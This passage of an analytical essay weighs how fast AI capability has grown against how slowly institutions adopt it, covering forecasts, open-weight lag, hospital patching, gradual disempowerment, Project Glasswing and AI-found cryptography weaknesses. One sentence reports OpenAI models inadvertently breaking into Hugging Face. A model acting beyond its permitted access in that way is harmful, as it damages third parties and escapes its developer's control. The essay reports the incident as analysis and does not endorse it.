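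The share of respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI stayed at about 37% from 2025 to 2026. That figure could miss an increase, since a company whose gains rose from 1% of profit to 4% would answer yes both times. But the share reporting gains of at least 5% of profit was also flat, at about 6%.

Meanwhile 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. McKinsey asked only people who use AI at work, most of them executives or senior managers. Even so, many people think they are getting more done at companies that see no benefit in their accounts. Staff may spend the time they save on work that brings in no money, or on checking the AI's output. Some of the benefit may also go to customers. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time and competition forces them to cut their fees, AI has spread through the profession without adding to any firm's profits.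 Profit is therefore a better guide to who gains from AI than to how far it has spread.

Managers have also overestimated how soon AI would reduce their workforces. The share who predicted AI-related job losses in McKinsey's 2025 survey was about double the share who reported them a year later. American businesses, by contrast, underestimated how many of them would use AI. People seem to adopt AI somewhat sooner than they expect but take longer than expected to reorganise around it.

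International comparisons also suggest that the speed of AI's spread depends partly on organisations. Workers in Europe can use largely the same AI products as Americans but use them much less. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) attribute an important share of the differences to the mix of workers and firms. They also found that workers used AI more where firms actively encouraged it, and that use was closely related to how firms manage their staff.

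### Revenue and forecasts

Revenue suggests a faster spread. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.) The two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which most readers took as an extremely aggressive scenario, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

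AI companies' revenue reflects work that surveys of workers miss. A programmer might spend ten minutes instructing a coding agent that then works all afternoon. Asked how many hours AI assisted them, the programmer might reasonably answer "ten minutes", but the AI company charges for the afternoon's work. As agents do more, surveys of work hours will become a worse measure of how much work AI does.

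Revenue has its own weaknesses as a measure of diffusion. A few large customers can account for much of it, and the hundreds of millions of people who use free chatbots add nothing to it. It is also still small relative to the economy. American GDP is about $33 trillion, so $100 billion would be 0.3% of it even if every dollar came from American customers. Customers may be getting much more value than they pay for, which revenue doesn't measure.

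Companies are investing much larger sums in AI, but this spending is evidence of what they expect rather than of what people are using. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide will invest over $1 trillion in AI in 2026, and concludes that for now AI looks more like a boom in capital spending than a revolution in productivity.

Todd's other comparisons are more informative when capability is separated from use. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI scored 94% by September. Todd also predicted 23% on a test of competitive programming by the same date, well above the average forecast, and AI reached 53% a year early.

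Forecasters also underestimated use, but by less. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd, who argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

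So Todd's headline claim that almost everyone underestimated AI holds mainly for what AI can do. It holds less strongly for how much people use AI, and so far it doesn't hold for AI's effect on the economy.

### The gap between capability and use

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's models solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported followed in November.

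Only a year earlier, both camps had expected AI would probably still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. Business use changed much less over the same period.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath | 40% (end of year) | 94% (September) |
| US businesses using AI | About 18% (end of year) | 25.0% (December) |
| US employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 46% (fourth quarter) | 52% (second quarter) |
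| McKinsey respondents attributing any profit to AI | About 37% | 37% |

These rows have no common unit, so a 54-point rise in a test score and a seven-point rise in business use don't show that capability grew eight times as fast as use. A test score can jump from 40% to 94% because many of its problems are similarly difficult, and a model that can solve some of them is close to solving the rest. Still, it is hard to think of a reasonable scale on which business use kept pace with capability.

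Part of the explanation is that failed attempts do unusually little harm in mathematics. An AI system can try a thousand approaches to a proof, and a computer can easily reject every wrong one. Most office work has no such check. In their joint statement for Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the three researchers from *AI 2027* said they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Even a system that books the right flight 95 times out of 100 could send someone to the wrong city.

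Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts this gap. They argued in 2025 that methods could improve arbitrarily fast without a matching change in the economy, and 2026 looks much like that. The mathematical results are also less of a problem for their theory than they first appear, because proofs don't require experiments on people or organisations. They say that much of the most valuable new knowledge will require such experiments, from drug trials to tests of economic policy, and that society will limit how fast anyone can run them.

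People who hold the superintelligence view can cite the same gap just as fairly, because they also expected AI to spread gradually through the economy before strong AGI. They said capability would change quickly, and it did. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In their view, slow adoption by law firms and hospitals is weak evidence about what comes next, because the step that matters is the automation of AI research, which happens inside a few companies.

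The gap could become evidence for one side if it closed suddenly. If AI's share of work hours rose from 6% to 30% within two years, including in hospitals and other places where errors have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain how institutions had reorganised so fast, and the electric factory would look like a poor precedent. Several more years of slow growth would strengthen their case about the economy but would be much weaker evidence against the superintelligence view, unless progress in the laboratories also slowed.

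## What slow adoption gives society time to do

By mid-2026 generative AI assisted with about 6% of American work hours, so most work has yet to change. The fourth premise is that this delay gives society time to adapt. Whether it does depends on how people use the time and on whether a given danger can arise only after institutions adopt AI.

### What adaptation involves

Adapting to a technology means learning from its early failures, writing rules for it, retraining workers and redesigning organisations. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats resilience as the capacity to do this. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which explains the same framework, after a capability has spread people can still prevent harmful uses, defend against the first harm that a use causes, and repair the damage that follows.

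Suppose a benefits agency starts using AI to assess claims. It could require a caseworker to approve every rejection, have staff check a sample of rejections before payments stop, and offer quick appeals with back pay. The agency would need months to set this up, and it would struggle to do it well before seeing what kinds of mistakes the system makes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of such learning is the self-driving car, which developers tested in small numbers and gradually harder conditions, so a fault in the early software could not hurt thousands of people at once. Their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how several American regulators watched the trials, set standards and gathered evidence, with the power to revoke a company's licence. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Uber had to sell its self-driving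 unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies' safety records helped cause these outcomes. They compare only four companies (the fourth is Tesla), which is too few to settle the matter, but the slow rollout let regulators act while few of the cars were on the road.

Their other example, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, fits the argument less neatly. American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, and automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Within weeks, regulators approved a trial of new circuit breakers, which paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% in five minutes. But high-frequency trading was already common, so slow adoption had little to do with this success. Regulators could act quickly because the failure was obvious, most of the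 damage was reversible, and they had clear authority over the exchanges.

Social media lacked those advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators have been slow to deal with recommendation algorithms, and that competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely on them more. Investigators can usually find out why a car crashed, but it is hard to tell whether an algorithm contributed to a teenager's depression, and researchers still disagree about the effects in general. Years of use have therefore taught society much less about recommendation algorithms than about self-driving cars.

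Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust. If employers phase out a clerical job over 15 years instead of two, many clerks will retire or move on in the ordinary way, school-leavers can train for something else, and far fewer people will lose their jobs in mid-career. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to strengthen safety nets and fund training, since companies tend to spend too little on skills that benefit everyone.

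However, people may react to AI before it arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. A firm that stops training junior accountants now will have fewer senior ones in ten years, whether or not AI can do the work by then. People can expect too much too soon, as did the managers in McKinsey's survey who overestimated AI-related job losses.

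### Two clocks

Two delays matter to the fourth premise. The *adoption clock* runs from when a capability first exists until institutions use it. The *access clock* runs from when a capability first appears in a frontier model until almost anyone can obtain it. It usually stops when a developer releases an *open-weight model* with the same capability. Anyone can download such a model, run it privately and remove its safeguards.

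Old narrow models still in production are evidence only about how quickly organizations adopt AI. A court's reasons for keeping an old regression model don't affect how soon someone outside the court can download a capable model.

Many hospitals kept Epic's first sepsis model for years after its replacement came out, whereas open-weight models catch up with closed ones in months. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay for hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results of two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost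 seven months before it. AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months for most of 2025.

Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index since January 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that a newer Z.ai model was six to seven months behind in hacking skills. Because the two organisations use different tests, this does not show that the gap has started to widen again. Estimates also depend on the measure used, and *How far behind are open models* includes one gap of around ten months, which an open model closed in early 2026. All these estimates count from a closed model's release, but its developer has the capability earlier, so the full delay is somewhat longer.

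Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the public gets access to new AI capabilities quickly. In their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities is "at most a few months ...". If restrictions can gain only a few months, they argue, governments should concentrate on preparing for dangerous capabilities to become public instead of trying to stop them from spreading.

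Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a related proposal in April 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner calls the period before a dangerous capability becomes widespread an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for instance by helping water companies improve their security or stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

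Toner reasons that building the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can therefore hope to keep track of the few companies at the frontier, because they need enormous computing clusters. It has much less chance of containing a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, because within a couple of years a model with that ability may run on a gaming computer.

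Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting a capability earlier or by delaying its spread. Suppose forecasters can tell that a capability is coming six months before any frontier model has it, and open-weight models gain it five months after the first frontier model does. Defenders then have 11 months to prepare. Forecasting the capability three months earlier would help them as much as delaying its spread by three months, without restricting anyone. Toner supports both approaches, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models closed for a while.

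Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several threats might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. Toner also excludes the risk of losing control of AI systems from this argument, since society has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people.

### When slow institutions have to defend themselves

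Slowness is also risky, because an institution that takes years to replace a scoring model may take just as long to repair its software or change its rules. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that criminals who hold data to ransom can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and face real danger.

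Hospitals provide the most detailed evidence. Security Magazine reports the results of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into an organisation's systems with its permission. Healthcare organisations took 244 days to fix half of their serious weaknesses, and transport companies took 43. The healthcare figure, about eight months, is longer than AISI's estimate of the access clock. If a frontier model exposed a new set of weaknesses, healthcare organisations working at that pace would still have more than half of them to fix when an open-weight model caught up, while transport companies would have fixed most of theirs.

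Some recent figures are worse. Healthcare providers dealt with 6% of their risks in the first half of 2026, down from 23% a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Fortified Health Security reported by Cybersecurity Dive. In a survey described in Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks*, 44% of healthcare organisations said they used devices with known, unpatched flaws, and 28% used devices that the maker no longer supported. However, 82% had installed or were trying out software that blocks attacks on such flaws. Both sets of figures come from companies that sell security products and so have an interest in alarming hospitals.

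Some of the causes also keep old predictive models in place. Digital Health Insights reports that medical device makers may limit patches because a change can trigger new validation requirements, and that long testing cycles delay the fixes they do issue. A rule that stops a hospital from installing an untested diagnostic tool can also delay repairs to a scanner. These figures describe healthcare organisations in general, not specifically those that kept Epic's first sepsis model, so the connection rests on shared causes rather than a direct comparison.

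Other organisations are also falling behind. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 of them for its yearly security report. They fully fixed 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be exploited by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to finish a fix rose from 32 to 43 days. But organisations had about 50% more of these flaws to deal with, according to CPO Magazine. An organisation that fixed 38% of 100 flaws one year and 26% of 150 the next would have fixed 38 and then 39. Security teams seem to have worked about as fast as before while their workload grew. Verizon's data end in October 2025, six months before AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability it had seen.

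Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting attacks ever since, according to *Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see the same pattern with AI, whose use in running power grids and other essential services is spreading faster than operators can make it safe. If they are right, slow adoption is not protecting these services even from faults in their own AI. Pendleton and colleagues want operators to build in safeguards now, because changes will cost far more once the grid depends on the technology.

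This objection applies to some dangers much more than others. A hospital that is slow to patch its scanners will probably also be slow to let AI choose treatments, so its patients will avoid some of the early mistakes. The same slowness leaves them more vulnerable to attackers, who can move faster than the hospital. Slow adoption can also make attacks worse if the best defence is an AI product.

### Reform instead of delay

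Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend relying on delay. In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but say that these institutions need serious reform. They accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, but they object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

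Kapoor and colleagues use clinical trials as their main illustration. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while sceptics answer that finding drugs is only part of the work, because trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but think the sceptics should also ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could approve drugs differently without making them less safe.

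The 2025 essay applies similar reasoning to government. New York City launched a chatbot without enough testing, and the chatbot told businesses to break the law. But an agency that avoids AI altogether does not stop the public from using it. People already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare because the rules are complicated, and the agencies have no say in the answers. Clear rules can also speed up adoption. After the Federal Aviation Administration set requirements for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

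Reform also requires institutions to change, and the slowness of institutional change is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. They acknowledge this difficulty in their reply to Thompson. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to act, and they doubt that the federal government is good at any of this. They blame decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions. They say there has been little concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency requirements and legal protection for safety researchers.

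Rules change at very different speeds. American bank regulators kept the same guidance on models for 15 years, but one of them then produced a framework for generative AI within seven months. The stock market's circuit breakers took weeks. Regulators seem able to move quickly when a single body has authority and can see the problem. But a fast rule would not provide the staff to repair the computers of several thousand hospitals and school districts. The fourth premise should therefore say that slow uptake leaves society time to adapt only if institutions can change their defences faster than they change their other systems.

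### Gradual loss of human influence

Some people worry most about the effects of decades of smooth adoption. Kulveit and colleagues describe a risk they call *gradual disempowerment*, which requires neither a sudden jump in ability nor a plot by AI systems. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

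A state that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less need to listen to them. A government that raised most of its money from AI companies might be in the same position. Attempts to fix one part of the problem could also worsen another. For example, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would rely for that income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

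Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken human supervision, because a company that insists on close supervision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor instead predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, because poorly controlled systems will make too many mistakes to be profitable. Most British financial firms use AI agents, but so far very few give them much autonomy. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it is weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect the pressure to reduce supervision to grow as AI becomes more reliable and supervision catches fewer errors.

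*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. Narayanan and Kapoor take inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy very seriously but think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

This danger depends on wide adoption. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and then to people who cannot afford basic necessities. Slow adoption would stretch out each step and leave more time to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using that time to track measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the share of national income that goes to workers, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century.

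But a slow loss of influence may never produce an event like the Flash Crash that forces regulators to act. Each step could look like an improvement, such as cheaper goods or more efficient public services. People might disagree for years about whether anything was wrong, as they have about social media. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The value of slow adoption therefore differs from one harm to another.

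| Harm | Does it grow with adoption? | What slow adoption provides |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Yes, because employers have to use AI in place of workers | Time for retraining and for workers to retire or move, unless firms cut training early |
| Errors in automated decisions | Yes, because each new user exposes more people to the same faults | A chance to find faults in small trials, where someone can trace the cause |
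| Gradual loss of human influence | Yes, because AI has to replace people across the economy and government | Time to measure the change and respond, though no single failure may prompt a response |
| Misuse by a few actors | Not necessarily, since one capable group may be enough | Little protection, and more exposure where institutions are slow to repair their systems |
| Automated AI research | Not necessarily, since a few companies could do it internally | Little direct protection, because courts and hospitals need not take part |

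## Misuse that needs no wide adoption

The fifth premise is that slow adoption gives society time to deal with the gravest risks from AI. This is hard to defend for deliberate harm, because an attacker with access to a capable model doesn't need the wider economy to have adopted AI. Someone can use a model to try to break into a water company's computers even if the company doesn't use AI and the local court still relies on a 2005 risk score.

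In their May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who wants to do harm with AI "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

### Jobs and misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the same reply that their arguments about jobs and misuse are separate. The argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, while the one about misuse rests on how well society prepares and on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. If every American court replaced its regression with a transformer tomorrow, the argument about jobs would be in doubt, but the argument about misuse would be as strong as before.

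In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts the first argument but doubts the second. Thompson calls the original essay one of the wisest pieces of writing about AI. Three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. Thompson then asks what would follow if the essay were wrong.

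Narayanan and Kapoor summarize Thompson as arguing that AI develops abilities its makers did not foresee, so earlier technologies are a poor guide and "extraordinary" rules are justified to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They object that Thompson never specifies those rules. But a month before Thompson's essay, Anthropic had decided that one of its models was too dangerous to sell to everyone.

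### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos Preview for general use, but found that it could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 7 April 2026, the company announced Project Glasswing, in which it would share the model with a group of organisations that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar (Anthropic, 2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

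Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic reported how far repairs to the serious flaws had progressed.

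| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Model rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Security researchers checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers fixed it | 75 |

Most of the flaws the model flagged were real, but it overrated the severity of almost a third of the real ones. Anthropic sent some of the 530 reports unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

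The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings by November, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded just 15 more fixes. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

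The count from VulnCheck, which sells security information, understates what Glasswing achieved. Mozilla alone had fixed more than 217 flaws by May, so the count must leave out at least some of the partners' repairs to their own products. Anthropic also acknowledged in May that it was probably missing maintainers' unannounced fixes. Even so, people were clearly finding flaws much faster than they were fixing them, at least in software that depends on volunteers.

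Glasswing shows that a dangerous capability can arrive long before wide adoption. While Americans still did most of their work without AI, one company had a model that could find flaws in software used all over the world.

No catastrophe followed. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. That count leaves out attacks nobody noticed. The people who had the model also wanted the flaws fixed, so the count is weak evidence of what would have happened if criminals had obtained the model first.

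AI models have since caused real breaches. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner. The incident shows that a model can break into a company even if no one besides its developer has adopted it.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and much else by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a faster method, systems everywhere can become weaker at once, even if their software has no bugs.

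AI models had made some progress on such problems by summer 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

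The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had already responded on 2 December in a joint statement with two other agencies. The agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. They also said widespread use of such AI capabilities, including by criminals and hostile states, was inevitable.

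The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. These newer methods are designed to withstand attacks by a future quantum computer, and they also help against the new weaknesses because they rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI said their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency.

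Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was calmer. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC kept its existing timetable, which says organisations should move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said this encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

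The cryptography findings support the reply to the fifth premise more strongly than Glasswing does, because the companies had not released the models they were testing. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could probably do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

But nobody has reported an attack that uses the findings, and outsiders can't judge how practical one would be. A weakness can make a code much easier to break in theory but still too hard to break in practice. Two days before the companies' statement, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

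Timing also helped. In July, after the HAWK result, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the world was already moving to new algorithms. Ten years earlier, organisations had no approved post-quantum standards to move to.

The move itself is another example of slow diffusion, and here the slowness is a danger. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. American government agencies have much longer. According to Matishak and Martin, a June executive order gave them until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. (Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition.)

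Old cryptography stays in use for some of the same reasons as old predictive models. It works, other systems depend on it, and replacing it is expensive. But delay does more harm with cryptography. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If someone copied a hospital's encrypted records in 2026, the hospital could not protect those copies by switching to newer cryptography in 2030.

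### Whether defenders can keep up

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as the answer to misuse. They argue that the main defences should lie outside the AI model, because the model often lacks the context needed to detect misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a shop or a fraudster. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

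For software flaws, their precedent is an earlier generation of automated tools, such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. For years, such tools have been better than people at finding flaws on a large scale, and anyone, including criminals, can download them. Yet they became mainly defensive tools. Developers have better access to their own systems than attackers do, and people working on defence paid for much of the tools' development.

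Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to upset the balance again for a while, and they call Glasswing important but insufficient.

Their precedent shows that defenders can be better at finding flaws, but finding a flaw does not remove it. Suppose defenders get a new bug-finding model *h* weeks before attackers do and find a certain flaw at once. The developer then needs *w* weeks to write a fix, and users need *i* weeks to install it. The defenders finish in time if

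*w* + *i* < *h*

In an invented example, defenders find a software flaw 21 weeks before attackers do. A browser company writes a fix in two weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to nearly all users within another four, 15 weeks before attackers find the flaw. The maker of a hospital scanner also writes its fix in two weeks, but hospitals take 35 weeks to test and install it, so attackers have 16 weeks to use the flaw.

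The 35-week figure is realistic because healthcare organisations took about that long to fix half of the serious weaknesses found in tests that Security Magazine reported. The history of fuzzers is therefore a better guide to browsers than to hospitals. Anthropic also warns that models like Mythos make it much cheaper and quicker to find and exploit flaws, which leaves less time to fix them.

AI can also speed up the repairs. Anthropic's business customers used one of its publicly available models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were mostly repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for volunteers. One bank in Glasswing also used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

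Officials and companies think defenders have little time. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said in a statement that the timeline was months instead of years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, said organisations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Many of those companies sell AI or security products. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November, forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

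These forecasts are too recent to judge. If they are right, the attacks will come while most organisations are still adopting AI, and slow adoption will not have delayed them.

### Biological attacks

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that, besides information, a biological attacker has to obtain materials, gain access to specialised equipment and have practical skill that is hard to learn from a text. Governments can make several of these steps harder, for example by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders and by tracking dangerous materials. Both measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

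Better screening of materials could offset much of the help AI gives an attacker. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attacker needs information, materials and skill, and has an independent 10% chance of obtaining each. The chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If AI raises the chance of getting the information to 90%, the overall chance rises ninefold, to 0.9%. If better screening then cuts the chance of obtaining materials to 2%, the overall chance falls to 0.18%, less than twice the original.

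By the same arithmetic, if AI could coach a novice through practical problems and raise the chance of having enough skill to 50%, the overall chance would be 0.9% even with the better screening. More people might also try if they thought they could succeed. Protecting a society from a new disease also takes longer than repairing a software flaw, which a company can often do within weeks. The need for materials and skill is a good reason to think that a capable model alone is not enough for a biological attack, but that need doesn't depend on how fast businesses adopt AI.

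### Restricting access

The case for restricting access is that it gives defenders a longer head start. In the scanner example, keeping the model from attackers for another 17 weeks would give hospitals just enough time to install the fix. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because, it said in May, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The independent software developer Simon Willison agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

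OpenAI later took a similar step. In September it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Restrictions also keep defenders out. Glasswing began with some of the world's largest technology companies, while a small firm that wrote software for hospitals had to use weaker models. In October, Anthropic widened access by folding Glasswing into a scheme with three levels of access, according to Drew Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if model makers train away the ability to find bugs, defenders will lose it while determined attackers can train models of their own.

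Secrecy can also do harm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the US government had warned of weak cryptography without naming the algorithms, while the experts who knew the details had to keep quiet. Soghoian feared that other people, left to guess, would rush to replace their cryptography and bring down important systems. But naming the algorithms would also have told attackers where to look. Organisations know which standards to move to even without the details, so the secrecy mainly makes it harder for them to decide how fast to switch.

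Companies imposed these limits on their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about government restrictions. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it targets harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who would not cause that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, they see voluntary pre-release tests as fairly mild, and they think the tests could give defenders useful time.

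Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could keep dangerous capabilities scarce for long. Nuclear non-proliferation has required treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military action, although bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. To maintain that gap, a government would have to license new models, restrict open-weight ones and perhaps limit where researchers could work. Narayanan and Kapoor want supporters of restriction to say in advance which of these steps they would refuse to take.

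They also cite the US government's earlier attempt to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. The government controlled exports, proposed compulsory backdoors and investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later government decisions reversed these policies, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. The comparison has limits because encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a bug-finding model can also be used to attack other people's systems.

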